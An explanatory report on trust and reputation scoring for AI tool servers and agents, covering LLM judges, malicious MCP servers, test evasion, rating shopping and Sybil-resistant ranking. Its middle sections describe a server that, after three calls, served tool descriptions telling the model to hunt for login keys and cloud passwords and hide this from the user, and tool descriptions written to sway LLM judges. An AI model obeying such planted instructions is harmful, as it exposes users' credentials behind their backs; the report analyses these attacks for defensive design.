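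For work that needs judgement, the researchers asked 14 language models to rate answers to 120 requests. Human raters had found 48 of the answers good enough and 72 not.

| Model | Poor answers approved (of 72) | Good answers not approved (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

The models that approved fewer poor answers also turned down more good ones. Stronger models with clearer rules might do much better, since most of these models are small and a helpfulness rating differs from a verdict on whether a server broke a rule.

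Adding more judges didn't help. Committees of one, three, five and seven small models decided by majority vote, and each size typically approved 44 or 45 of the 72 poor answers. One reason is that five of the models each approved more than half of the poor answers, and a majority vote among such judges is no better than asking one of them. Another may be that the models make the same mistakes. Gemma 4 E4B reviewed the same answers as Qwen3.5 9B and gave a usable vote on 17 of the poor answers Qwen had approved. It opposed none of them.

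Sun and colleagues give a formula for the effect of shared errors. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 15 judges are worth about four, and no number of judges is worth more than five. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time, a committee of any size could still be wrong in 2% of cases.

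*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models with web search on 259 disputed Polymarket bets, instructing them to use only information from before UMA's decision. The models' answers matched UMA's in 71% to 90% of cases. This is encouraging because a model can judge a dispute without a 48-hour vote. But the study treated UMA's verdict as the right answer, so a model that answered "no" to the minerals bet would have counted as wrong. Some later news may also have reached the models despite the instruction.

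The same test shows how the operator of an AI judge could corrupt its rulings without bribing anyone. Each model answered every question three times. GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on only 64% of questions, compared with 96% for Qwen Max. The operator of an inconsistent judge could ask repeatedly and publish the answer they liked. A court could prevent this by fixing the model, its instructions and the number of runs before the case begins, and by letting others repeat the runs.

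Persuasion is harder to rule out. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which wording changed the choices of AI shoppers and negotiators, and one in which hidden instructions changed how a shopping agent ranked products. These agents were buying things rather than judging disputes, so it is still uncertain how far a clever argument would sway an AI judge. As a defence, the researchers suggest giving the judge a standard summary of the facts that stays the same however the parties phrase their case.

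That defence is hard to apply to the invoice server, because the judge has to read the tool description to decide whether it is malicious, and someone may have written that description to manipulate language models. An added sentence, such as a claim that security auditors have already approved the tool, could mislead the judge as well as the client. Giving the judge a summary without the original wording would remove this danger, but it would also remove most of the evidence.

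## Can a server keep a good score and still do harm?

Even if every reporter is honest and every judge decides correctly, a tool server with an excellent score can still steal from its users, because the score covers only the past behavior that reporters could see.

### Fifteen clean versions

In September 2025, a developer published postmark-mcp, a tool server that let AI assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark was not involved. Users installed the package from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, and ran it on their own computers. According to the security company Koi, the developer copied Postmark's public code, and versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer.

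This tool was apparently legitimate for only two days before becoming malicious, though Koi warns that such tools can be legitimate for months first. The Hacker News (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. The developer released fifteen clean versions in that time, so a score based on the number of versions would have made the record look long. The developer's history was more substantial. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* describes an active GitHub profile that looked genuine, and The Hacker News counted 31 other packages from the same account.

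Few users could have noticed the added blind copy, because the assistant's emails still arrived and recipients can't see blind copies. Koi says nothing else changed in version 1.0.16, so a reporter who compared the tool definitions would have found no difference. One more recipient also adds almost nothing to the response time. Under Dominion Observatory's formula, the server would have kept full marks for behaviour.

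The theft left traces elsewhere. Postmark's customers could have found the unfamiliar address in their email logs. Because the code was on users' machines, anyone could also have compared the last two versions. Koi, which sells this kind of monitoring, says its software flagged the new version and its researchers then found the line. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in a public vulnerability database, appeared nine days after the malicious release. If postmark-mcp had been a remote server, users could not have read its code.

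Nobody knows how many emails the developer collected. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the server, but this assumes that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but this didn't protect people who had already installed it.

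A server can also change even if its operator is honest. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server that an administrator had pinned to one exact release. Over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages, because the launcher downloaded them again whenever it rebuilt the installation. Of the 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handles encryption. Reports from the first week therefore described different code from what was running in the fifth, even though the server's version number was the same. The security company Corelight froze five servers completely, and their package lists stayed the same through 457 starts over two weeks. But frozen code misses security fixes, so someone has to keep updating it.

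### Passing the tests

An operator can try to hide harm from tests by behaving well whenever one seems likely. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that did this, which the company Pillar Security found in August 2026. The server, called productivity-suite, offered to format and summarise text. It counted each client's calls, and after the third it changed the tool descriptions and prompts it returned. The new text contained instructions for the language model to look for login keys and cloud passwords on the user's computer and to hide the search from the user. A tester who made one or two calls would have seen two harmless tools.

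One GitHub account tried to spread the server through 23 pull requests (proposed changes to other people's projects) in 74 minutes. None of the projects had merged the change when Pillar Security checked, and Fogel reports no victims.

A scorer that made ten calls as the same client would have caught productivity-suite, but one that connected as a new client for every test might never have reached the threshold. The operator could raise the threshold to 100 calls, but the server would then never attack anyone who stopped at 99. A test therefore needs only about as many calls as an ordinary customer makes, which cost little on a free text tool but are expensive on a paid search service.

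Operators can also recognise tests from signs such as requests that arrive every 17 minutes from the same address or invoices that name companies that don't exist. To avoid this, a scorer could ask volunteers to mix invoices with known totals into their normal work. For changed definitions, Fogel recommends that the client store a fingerprint of each definition when the user approves it, and ask again if the definition changes. This check doesn't depend on fooling the server. It would have exposed productivity-suite whatever its threshold, but it wouldn't have helped with postmark-mcp.

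A server can also cheat only some of its clients. Anchor's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor in All of Them* describes an example outside tool servers, in plugins for WordPress, a system for running websites. The attackers' malicious code showed spam pages only to Google's search crawler, so a site's owner saw nothing unusual.

Suppose the invoice server steals from one client in 1,000, chosen at random. Even if every victim reports the theft, 99.9% of reports are good. A scorer that sends 100 test clients has a 9.5% chance of including a victim (1 − 0.999^100) and needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If the operator instead targets invoices above $100,000, no number of tests with small invoices will reveal the theft. Scorers could make an average less misleading by publishing the worst confirmed fault beside it.

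### When betrayal pays

A patient operator can behave well towards everyone until a large enough prize appears. How large it has to be depends on what the operator would lose. Let G be the gain from betraying users, p the chance that someone catches the operator, L the stake it would lose, and V the future income it would lose. An honest operator keeps V. A dishonest one gains G, keeps V with probability 1 − p, and loses L with probability p. Betrayal pays if

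G + (1 − p)V − pL > V

which simplifies to

G > p(L + V)

Suppose the invoice server's operator has staked $1,000. With a 50% cap on slashing, L is $500. If V is $600 and p is 0.5, betrayal pays for any gain above 0.5 × (500 + 600), or $550. Some changes to the example make a large difference:

| Situation | Betrayal pays above |
|---|---|
| The original example | $550 |
| A jury can take the whole stake | $800 |
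| The operator has already withdrawn the stake | $300 |
| The operator plans to close the server anyway | $250 |
| The operator has withdrawn the stake and plans to close | $0 |
| The chance of getting caught is 5% | $55 |

Detection matters more here than the size of the penalty. Removing the cap raises the threshold by less than half, while a theft that is rarely detected lowers it to a tenth. The formula leaves out prosecution and conscience, which would both deter some operators.

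A good score also makes the prize bigger, because it attracts customers. Suppose that betrayal would bring in $5 per customer, and that each customer is worth $4 in future income. With N customers, p at 0.5 and L still $500, betrayal pays if

5N > 0.5 × (500 + 4N)

or when N is more than 83. With 80 customers, the operator would gain $400 and lose $410 on average. With 150, it would gain $750 and lose $550. A stake that kept a new server honest may therefore be too small once the server is popular. At 1,000 customers, L would have to be at least $6,000, which means a stake of $12,000 under the 50% cap.

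If stolen data brought in less than $2 per customer, the expected loss of future income would grow faster than the gain from theft, so growth would make theft less tempting. A server that reads menus may therefore become more reliable as it grows, while one that handles passwords may become less so. Clients can also reduce the gain from theft by giving a server only the data it needs for each call.

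### New names and bought ones

The future income V is at risk only if the bad record follows the operator. If the operator can start again under a new name, it instead bears the cost of restarting, D, which includes the business it misses while the new server builds a record. D replaces V in the inequality whenever D is less than V. If restarting costs $100, betrayal in the original example is profitable when it brings in more than 0.5 × (500 + 100), or $300.

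In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled strangers who meet repeatedly and can change their names. They found that cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers badly at first, making them "pay their dues". They also proved that, with many players and occasional mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation. This distrust of newcomers wastes many good deals, but without it cheats could start again under a new name whenever they liked.

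An operator can also buy a good record. ERC-8004 attaches reports to an identity number, and the 2025 draft by De Rossi and colleagues lets the holder change both the web domain and the controlling address while keeping that number. Identities also change hands in the deployed registries, as with Nookplot. Transfers have honest uses, such as selling a business or replacing a possibly stolen key, but the buyer also takes over the trust that the seller earned.

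A dishonest buyer can often pay more for a server than an honest one. If the invoice server's future income is worth $600, an honest buyer would pay up to $600. A buyer who expected to steal $2,000, with the same 50% chance of losing the income and being slashed $500, could pay up to 2,000 + 0.5 × 600 − 0.5 × 500, or $2,050. The dishonest buyer can outbid the honest one whenever the theft would bring in more than $550, which is also the threshold at which the original operator would turn dishonest.

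The WordPress attackers took this route. According to Anchor, someone paid a six-figure sum for more than 30 plugins, one of which had been on an affected website since January 2019. Maruccia, in *Popular WordPress plugins backdoored after ownership change*, reports that the new owner added a backdoor in their first change to the code, then left it unused for eight months, until April 2026. Maruccia adds that WordPress has no reliable way to flag plugins that have changed owners.

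A scorer could reduce a server's score after a transfer and let the new owner earn it back. The reduction would lower the sale price of an honest business, and sellers could avoid it by handing over the private key without recording a transfer. If a company owns the server, someone can buy the company, and the registry entry won't change.

Other attackers fake a good record. The Hacker News' *SmartLoader Attack Uses Trojanized Oura MCP Server to Deploy StealC Infostealer* (2026) describes a group that copied a real tool server for health data from Oura's smart rings. The group used at least five fake GitHub accounts to make copies of the project and appear as contributors to the malicious version. It then listed that version, which installed password-stealing software, in a public directory. Researchers at the security company Straiker say the group spent months building credibility before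 it released the malware. A scoring system that gave points for contributors or copies would have rewarded the fake accounts' activity.

### What probation costs honest newcomers

Scorers can impose dues by putting every new server on probation, with a low or capped score. Suppose probation lasts 90 days and costs a new server $2 a day in lost business. An operator who restarts after a theft loses $180, but so does every honest newcomer. If 95 of every 100 new operators are honest, probation costs the honest ones $17,100 in total and the five cheats $900.

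In the example, a probation that costs $180 raises the threshold for betrayal from $250 to $340. To restore the full $550, and so make restarting as bad as losing the business, probation would have to cost $600. But an established server expects to earn only $600 in total, so an honest newcomer would have no reason to open.

Friedman and Resnick consider an entry fee as an alternative. Newcomers who pay it can be trusted from the start, but people who expect to earn little will stay away. A refundable stake costs honest operators less. Friedman and Resnick also propose free pseudonyms that nobody can replace, issued so that no one can tell which name belongs to which person. Operators could not then restart under a new name, but someone would have to verify that each applicant had never applied before, and an honest operator who was wrongly judged could never start over.

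Probation also does little against patient attackers. Microsoft traced an attack in June 2026 in which a harmless JavaScript package came out about 18 hours before the malicious version. A week's probation would have delayed that attacker, but the buyer of the WordPress plugins waited eight months. A longer wait helps mainly if someone tests the server during it in ways that give it a real opportunity to misbehave.

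### Scores that fade

A scorer can stop operators from relying on an old record by giving recent reports more weight. Suppose the invoice server receives the same number of reports every day. The reports are all good for 300 days, then all bad once the server stops returning correct totals. If the score is the percentage of good reports, it takes 200 days of bad reports to fall to 60. If each report loses half its weight every 30 days, the score reaches 60 in about 22 days. With a half-life of one day, it takes about 18 hours.

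Fading also helps operators recover their scores after their own misconduct. With a 30-day half-life, a server with an entirely bad record would be back at a score of 60 after 40 days of good behaviour. Fading also does nothing against a theft like the one in postmark-mcp, where reporters would have kept sending good reports.

*NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)* (Pelto, 2026) combines fading with probation and regular checks. The protocol scores AI agents, but most of its rules could apply to tool servers. An agent sends samples of its text to outside services called scanners, which measure how far the text departs from the agent's usual behaviour and sign their results. Everyone who deals with the agent then calculates a score between 0 and 1 from the signed results. By default, an agent with at least 0.7 counts as trusted, one between 0.4 and 0.7 is suspect, and one below 0.4 goes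 into quarantine and must reapply.

Without a new scan, a score T becomes

T × e^(−0.001t)

after t seconds, so it halves about every 12 minutes. An agent with a score of 0.9 would become suspect after four minutes and reach quarantine in under 14. Each clean scan adds at most 0.05. The draft allows slower fading for agents that are rarely active, but the slowest rate it lists for ordinary use still halves the score in under two hours. A tool server that customers called once a week would need constant scans just to keep its score.

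### Probation, scanners and silence in NBTP

New agents start with a score of 0.5, or 0.65 if they can prove that a person stands behind them, and can't rise above that score during probation. They have to send at least five signals over at least two hours to show that they are running, pass three reasoning challenges, and get results from three different scanners. Postmark-mcp behaved well for two days, so it would have outlasted the two-hour minimum.

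The default settings also cause trouble for honest newcomers. An agent needs a score of 0.7 to leave probation, but scores during probation are capped at 0.5 or 0.65, so on a literal reading no agent can leave. Scores also fade twice as fast during probation. If a newcomer at 0.5 gets one clean scan a minute, its score is at most 0.45 after the first scan, 0.41 after the second and 0.37 after the third, which puts it in quarantine. More frequent scans or different settings could prevent this decline, and the cap could end once the agent had met the other conditions. But these problems suggest that nobody has run the protocol for long with its default settings.

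Requiring three scanners protects against one that is corrupt or broken. The draft bars scanner operators from running the agents they measure. Every five minutes, all scanners receive the same test text, and the network excludes any whose results differ too much from the majority's. Three scanners with the same measuring software could still make the same mistakes. The larger weakness is that the agent chooses the text they scan, so three honest scanners can all approve a selected sample. If postmark-mcp had submitted the emails that users asked it to send, those emails would have contained no sign of the blind copies.

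Agents could send meaningless text to keep their scores fresh, so Pelto requires a short calculation for each request (50 to 200 milliseconds on an ordinary computer) and its scanners reject very repetitive text. These measures make it harder to send millions of fake samples, but a dishonest server needs only one good sample a minute.

Agents must send a signed signal at least every two minutes, and they become suspect after five minutes without one. They can recover as soon as the signal returns. If an agent goes quiet in two or more settings at once, such as a chat service and a payment network, its score falls by 40%. Pelto reasons that an agent under someone else's control may stop its normal work everywhere at the same time.

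When a tool server stops sending signals, the cause is more likely to be an outage or a developer who has lost interest, and a thief has every reason to keep the server running. Pelto concedes that a capable attacker could send just enough signals to avoid these penalties. The draft also acknowledges that an operator could pass the entry challenge with one AI model and then switch to another, or earn a high score in a setting where scores fade slowly and use it elsewhere. Similarly, a tool server could earn its score by formatting text and then start offering payments.

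### A warning sign without a tested baseline

NBTP measures how far an agent departs from its own past behaviour. A routine update could therefore lower an agent's score, while an agent that had stolen data since its first day would look consistent. Pelto says a system has a "calibration gap" when it lacks tested data on normal behaviour. Anyone running such a system must disclose the gap, present its scores as signs of risk, and not block an agent because of its score alone. The draft contains no tested data on normal behaviour and no trial results.

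The protocol is also one person's proposal. Pelto submitted the draft in April 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. In July, the public record still listed the draft as an individual submission that no group had taken up. It was due to expire on 6 October 2026, and there is no sign of a second version. Pelto's company, NirvanAI (2026), filed a patent disclosure for the protocol on the day the draft appeared, so the company may profit if others adopt the protocol.

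## Do competing scorers correct one another?

A client that uses only one scorer depends on that scorer's methods and business interests. If several scorers rate the same server, the client can compare their scores, and an attacker who corrupts one scorer doesn't control the rest. Each scorer can also specialise, for example in code scans or test calls, and clients can stop using one that proves unreliable. But competing scorers offer little protection if the operator picks which score the client sees, or if all the scorers make the same mistake.

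### Scores modelled on credit bureaus

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes a market for scores like the one for consumer credit, where bureaus such as Experian and Equifax collect evidence about the same people, apply secret formulas and may reach different scores. Lenders choose which bureau to believe. Hood invites these bureaus to score AI agents too. The draft is part of the Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), Hood's proposal for communication between agents, so it covers agents rather than tool servers.

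The draft standardises the parts that every scorer would share:

- a permanent identifier for each agent
- signed records of what agents have done, which scorers can use as evidence
- a score between 0 and 1, with new agents starting between 0.4 and 0.6
- the time at which the scorer calculated the score
- a signature that covers both the score and the time

Each scorer chooses its own formula. Hood calls the formula the scorer's intellectual property but also recommends publishing a description of it, including the weights. Publishing this description would help clients check a scorer but would also help operators game the score.

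The timestamp lets clients refuse old scores. Hood suggests a maximum age of 24 hours for read-only requests and 30 seconds for purchases. But the draft also lets scorers wait up to five minutes between updates for agents that make purchases. With five-minute updates, a score would be fresh enough for a purchase only 10% of the time. A score with a recent timestamp can also be based on old evidence, because a scorer can recalculate the same score from month-old reports every 30 seconds.

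The draft's biggest gap is that rival scorers currently have no approved way to deliver a second score. An agent's score is sent inside its identity document, and whoever issues the document signs both. Hood forbids sending scores any other way until there is a format for separate scores. The draft lists that format as unfinished work, along with a method for combining scores from several issuers. Operators presumably choose who issues their documents, so clients would see a score from a scorer that the operator picked.

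### Picking the best score

Suppose the invoice server has a true quality of 60, and three honest scorers rate it. Their scores are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of scores fall between 50 and 70. The operator advertises only the highest. The average advertised score is then

60 + 0.846 × 10 = 68.5

where 0.846 is the average of the highest of three draws from a standard normal distribution. The more scorers there are to choose from, the better the server looks:

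| Scorers to choose from | Average advertised score | Chance of advertising 70 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 16% |
| 2 | 65.6 | 29% |
| 3 | 68.5 | 40% |
| 5 | 71.6 | 58% |
| 10 | 75.4 | 82% |

Economists call this rating shopping, and it misleads clients even though no scorer has lied. In 2009, after the financial crisis, Skreta and Veldkamp asked why credit ratings had become inflated only recently, even though issuers of bonds and other assets had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s. They argued that assets had become more complex. Honest agencies disagree more about a complex asset, which gives the issuer a wider range of ratings to choose from.

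The same should be true of tool servers. The highest of three scores averages only 61.7 if scorers measure uptime with a standard deviation of 2, but 72.7 if they judge the quality of search results with a standard deviation of 15.

A client who knew that the operator had chosen from three scores could subtract 8.5 points. But the operator has no reason to reveal how many scorers it tried, and the same deduction would be unfair to an operator who had asked only one. It is easier to prevent shopping by making all the scores visible. An operator can hide a bad score if it comes from a private audit or from a scorer that publishes only with the operator's consent, but not if it comes from a public scorer that rates every server without asking.

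### When a second agency makes things worse

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, add the possibility that agencies inflate their ratings. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. An agency receives an imperfect signal of its quality and proposes a rating, but earns a fee only if the issuer agrees to publish the rating. The agency's reputation suffers if an investment it rated highly defaults. Some investors recognize inflated ratings, while others take every rating at face value.

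A second agency can give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a good rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, the second effect is larger under a broad range of assumptions, and the market works better with one agency than with two. In a version where reputation develops over two periods, one agency is always better. Agencies also inflate ratings more when more investors are trusting and when the issuer is large or returns often. As evidence, Bolton and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn's finding that corporate ratings got worse as the agency Fitch became a stronger competitor. Other changes in the market may have contributed.

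The result depends on who pays and who believes the ratings. In an earlier model by the same researchers, banks that recommend their own products give more honest advice when they compete. Unfortunately, tool servers could easily resemble the credit market. A client that lets any server with a score above 60 write data takes scores at face value on every call until someone changes the rule.

Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before they learn the rating, which removes the agency's reason to inflate it. Issuers could still hide the result, so agencies would also have to disclose every rating. A scorer of tool servers could adopt both rules by charging for tests in advance and publishing every score. Operators could still go only to scorers known to be lenient. A scorer paid in advance would also have less reason to test carefully, so Bolton and colleagues want someone to oversee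 agencies' methods too.

### Why rivals may fail together

Shared errors are as much a problem among scorers as among reporters. In the invoice server example, averaging three independent scores reduces the standard deviation from 10 to 5.8. If all three scorers buy the same reports and all the error comes from those reports, the standard deviation stays at 10. An operator who gets 90 false reports into the shared supply also raises all three scores at once.

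Scorers can also copy one another. A new scorer with no data of its own could publish the average of its rivals' scores, as Bittensor's validators used to copy the median. Clients may then mistake the copied score for independent confirmation.

Competing scorers are also less likely to correct one another if they depend on the same few customers. Bolton and colleagues cite US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) figures showing that, in one sample of deals backed by subprime mortgages, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. A rating agency that offended one of them therefore risked losing a large share of its income. If a few companies ran most of the paid tool servers and also paid for their scores, every scorer would have a reason to score those companies leniently.

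Existing MCP scorers share some inputs. Dominion Observatory's *Comparing MCP Trust Scoring Platforms* (2026) describes five of them as of April 2026, including itself:

| Scorer | Main evidence | Servers in its index |
|---|---|---|
| Dominion Observatory | Agents' reports and scheduled tests | 4,584 |
| MCP Scorecard | GitHub data and proof of origin | 4,484 |
| Zarq AI | Security, maintenance, popularity, documentation and ecosystem | More than 17,000 |
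| Glama | Quality of tool definitions, and metadata | Thousands |
| SkillsIndex | A five-point security checklist | More than 4,000 |

The comparison comes from a competitor, which presents itself as the only one of the five that observes running servers. At the time, though, it had no recorded interactions for most of the servers in its index. Dominion Observatory, MCP Scorecard and Zarq AI all draw partly on code repositories, so fake GitHub accounts like those behind the copied Oura server might mislead all three.

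Dominion Observatory compares the scorers' methods, but this doesn't show how often they disagree or which of them is right. To find that out, someone would have to collect every scorer's ratings of the same servers, preferably including some servers with planted faults.

### What disagreement looks like

Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record give some idea of what to expect from competing scorers. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The paper puts the figure for credit ratings at 0.99. Investors pay the ESG agencies, so companies shopping for favourable ratings can't explain the disagreement.

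To find the cause, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and split the disagreement into three parts:

- Measurement accounted for 56%. Two agencies might both rate a company's treatment of its workers, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases.
- Scope accounted for 38%. One agency might include lobbying while another leaves it out.
- Weight accounted for 6%. Agencies differ on how much each category should count.

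If tool-server scorers disagree for reasons similar to those of ESG raters, some popular remedies will achieve little. Hood suggests that scorers publish a separate mark for each dimension, such as provenance or behaviour, so that clients can apply their own weights. But weighting is the smallest source of disagreement among ESG ratings. A shared list of dimensions, as in AGTP and MCP-T, could reduce differences in scope but not in measurement, since one scorer might judge "security" by a code scan and another by past incidents.

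Five good marks from one scorer may also be much weaker evidence than five independent opinions. Berg and colleagues found that a company with a high mark in one category tended to get high marks from the same agency in others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores after the researchers allowed for the company and the category.

Scorers will probably agree more about uptime than about whether a server deserves trust. Credit agencies predict a fairly clear event, default, and Berg and colleagues think this partly explains why the agencies' ratings are so similar. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Many structured products with the top credit rating collapsed in 2007 and 2008, though the 0.99 figure may not cover such products.

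When raters disagree, a company may get opposite signals about the same change, which can weaken its incentive to improve. But requiring a single formula could be worse. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose a standard ESG rating because companies could manipulate it and researchers would have less reason to improve it. They also report that ESG ratings carry useful information despite the disagreement, especially about stock returns. An operator who has to satisfy five different formulas can't simply tune its tool server to one of them.

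### When web users could choose

Web security offers an earlier example of letting users choose whom to believe. A browser must check that the encryption key it receives from a site belongs to that site, and it normally accepts the key if any certificate authority on its built-in list has signed it. An attacker therefore needs only one careless authority, just as an operator who shops for ratings needs only one generous scorer.

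*Perspectives* (Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig, 2008) described another way to check keys. Servers called notaries request a site's key from different parts of the internet and record the keys they receive over time. If every notary has received the same key for months and your browser suddenly receives a different one, someone near you may be intercepting the connection. The research group had set up a few notaries itself, according to the software's announcement, *New Tool for SSH and self-signed HTTPS Authentication*.

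In 2011, the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike released Convergence, which extended this system with better privacy and speed and let users choose their notaries. Attackers had recently breached the certificate authority Comodo, but browsers could hardly remove it from their lists, because by one estimate doing so would have cut off secure access to about a quarter of the web. A Convergence user could drop a bad notary without losing access to any site, because the other notaries could check the same keys.

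Neither system became a standard part of browsers. One likely reason is that most people never open their security settings, so a browser maker would have had to choose notaries for them and make sure those notaries could handle requests from every user. If the notaries went down, honest sites might stop working. Users would have accepted these risks for protection against an attack that most of them would never notice.

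Tool-server clients may have a better chance, since a company's security team can choose scorers once for thousands of agents. Scorers could also copy the notaries' method by comparing the descriptions of read_invoice they each receive. That would expose a server that shows a malicious version to only a few clients, if a scorer or the client making the comparison saw that version. The comparison would not catch a server that showed everyone the same malicious text.

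### Combining the scores

A client that sees several scores needs a rule for combining them. Suppose the client requires a score of at least 60, a good server has a true quality of 70, and a bad one has 50. Three honest scorers have the same independent errors as before.

| Rule | Good server passes | Bad server passes |
|---|---|---|
| Use one chosen scorer | 84% | 16% |
| Use the highest of three | 99.6% | 40% |
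| Use the lowest of three | 60% | 0.4% |
| Use the median of three | 93% | 7% |

The median does better than a single scorer on both kinds of server. If all three scorers made exactly the same errors, every rule would give the result in the first row.

The rules also give power to different people. If the client uses the highest score, any one scorer can let a bad server through, so operators will look for the most generous or corruptible scorer. If the client uses the lowest score, any one scorer can block a server. A hostile scorer, perhaps one paid by a rival, could give the invoice server zero and block it whatever scores the others gave. Using the lowest score may still suit tasks that involve payments or passwords, where a mistake would do more harm than an interrupted job.

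An attacker needs two of the three scorers to control the median, but one can be enough to change the result in a close case. Suppose the scorers give a server 55, 58 and 64, so the median is 58. If the operator bribes the first scorer to report 100, the median becomes 64 and the server passes.

If anyone can become a scorer, an attacker can manipulate the median by creating many fake scorers, as with individual reports. The client therefore has to fix its list of scorers in advance, which also stops operators from choosing which score to show. But whoever writes the list gains power over both operators and scorers.

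Missing scores can undermine even a fixed list. An operator could refuse an account to the strictest scorer, leaving the client with scores from only the two more lenient scorers. If the client insisted on all three scores, any scorer could block a server by refusing to rate it. Requiring two of the three would limit both problems, and the client could treat a missing score as a warning.

Clients may do best to treat opinions and evidence differently. A client could take the median of the scores but let any single scorer block a server by supplying proof the client can check, such as two signed versions of a tool definition, the newer of which adds a password request. A hostile scorer could then not block a server just by giving it a zero.

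### Who scores the scorers?

A client can leave a bad scorer only if it can recognise one. It could check how often servers with high scores later do harm, but serious harm may be too rare for this to work quickly. Suppose a careful scorer and a careless one each approve 200 servers, and each year 0.5% of the careful scorer's servers steal data, compared with 1% of the careless scorer's. After a year, we would expect one theft by the careful scorer's servers and two by the careless scorer's. If the thefts are independent and all are discovered, there is about a 39% chance that the careless scorer's record looks at least as good as the careful one's.

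Control servers with planted faults would produce results sooner, but users would have to trust the organisation that runs them to keep them secret and refuse payments from scorers. In the draft, Hood leaves the reputation of scorers to bodies outside AGTP but suggests recording scores in a public log, which would prevent a scorer from secretly deleting the score of 95 it gave to a server that later stole passwords.

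Clients also have to act on what they learn. If the maker of a popular agent program chooses a default scorer and few users change it, that scorer will have most of the market even if it has many rivals. Operators will then work to please it, and other scorers will struggle to earn enough to test servers properly.

Official approval had a similar effect on credit ratings. In 1975 the SEC created a list of agencies whose ratings it recognised, and other authorities adopted the list. According to Bolton and colleagues, the list began with seven agencies, mergers reduced them to three, and the SEC added no others until 2003. Rules that let fund managers buy only investments with good ratings also gave those managers less reason to question the ratings.

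A maker of agent software could avoid a single default scorer by giving each new client three scorers drawn at random from an approved list. No scorer would then have every client, and an operator wouldn't know which scores a particular client used. The software maker would still decide which scorers were on the list, and may have its own tool servers to promote.

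## Can payment records replace staked reports?

Every design so far has to give somebody a reason to report honestly. When agents pay for calls through x402, a public ledger already shows who paid whom, so a client could judge a server by what other customers spend there, without asking anyone for a report. Nobody could file a false accusation against a server, and no jury would be needed. But the invoice server's operator can also pay itself from 300 wallets, and the ledger records those payments just as it records payments from real customers.

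### Why a single public ranking fails

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation rule is Sybil-proof. A rule is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of links between identities (who trusts or pays whom, and how much), so two identities in matching positions get the same score, whoever owns them. A ranking is Sybil-proof if nobody can catch up with a higher-ranked rival by creating extra identities. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), give a stronger version that holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

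Intuitively, an attacker can game a symmetric rule by copying the whole network. Suppose the invoice server ranks 40th among 1,000 identities. Its operator creates 1,000 new keys, one for each existing identity, and links them to one another exactly as the originals are linked. Whichever original ranks first, its copy has the same position in the copied network, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score. The operator now owns an identity tied for first place.

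A rule can avoid this result by starting from one particular user. The operator can copy you as well, but your client starts from the real you. No link leads from you to any of the copies, so they all score zero. The drawback is that the invoice server no longer has one public score. Each user sees a different score for it, and a user without links sees none.

### EigenTrust and maximum flow

EigenTrust gives every member of a file-sharing network one global trust value. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it to reduce downloads of fake files. Each member divides its trust among others in shares that add up to 1, and the shares count for more when they come from a member with a high score. A fixed part of all trust goes to members chosen in advance. The score t of member j is

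t_j = a × p_j + (1 − a) × Σ(c_ij × t_i)

where c_ij is the share that member i gives to j, p_j is j's share of the trust set aside for the chosen members, and a is the size of that fixed part.

Maximum flow instead treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the trust behind it. A server's score is the largest amount that could flow to it from you.

Suppose you are the only member chosen in advance, and a is 0.2. You give 7 units of trust to a translation server and 3 to the invoice server, and each of them trusts only you. The invoice server's operator then creates one Sybil, and the invoice server and the Sybil give all their trust to each other.

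| | EigenTrust before | EigenTrust after | Maximum flow before | Maximum flow after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation server | 31% | 20% | 7 | 7 |
| Invoice server | 13% | 24% | 3 | 3 |
| Sybil | – | 19% | – | 3 |

Under EigenTrust, trust that reaches the pair keeps circulating between them, so the invoice server overtakes the translation server. Under maximum flow, the invoice server's score stays at 3 because only 3 units can flow from you toward it, no matter how large the links further along are.

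But the Sybil also scores 3, and so would each of 100 Sybils. If your client tries any server that scores at least 3, the operator now has 101 chances to cheat you instead of one. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) therefore add up the scores of all the attacker's identities. By that measure, an attacker's gain under maximum flow has no limit.

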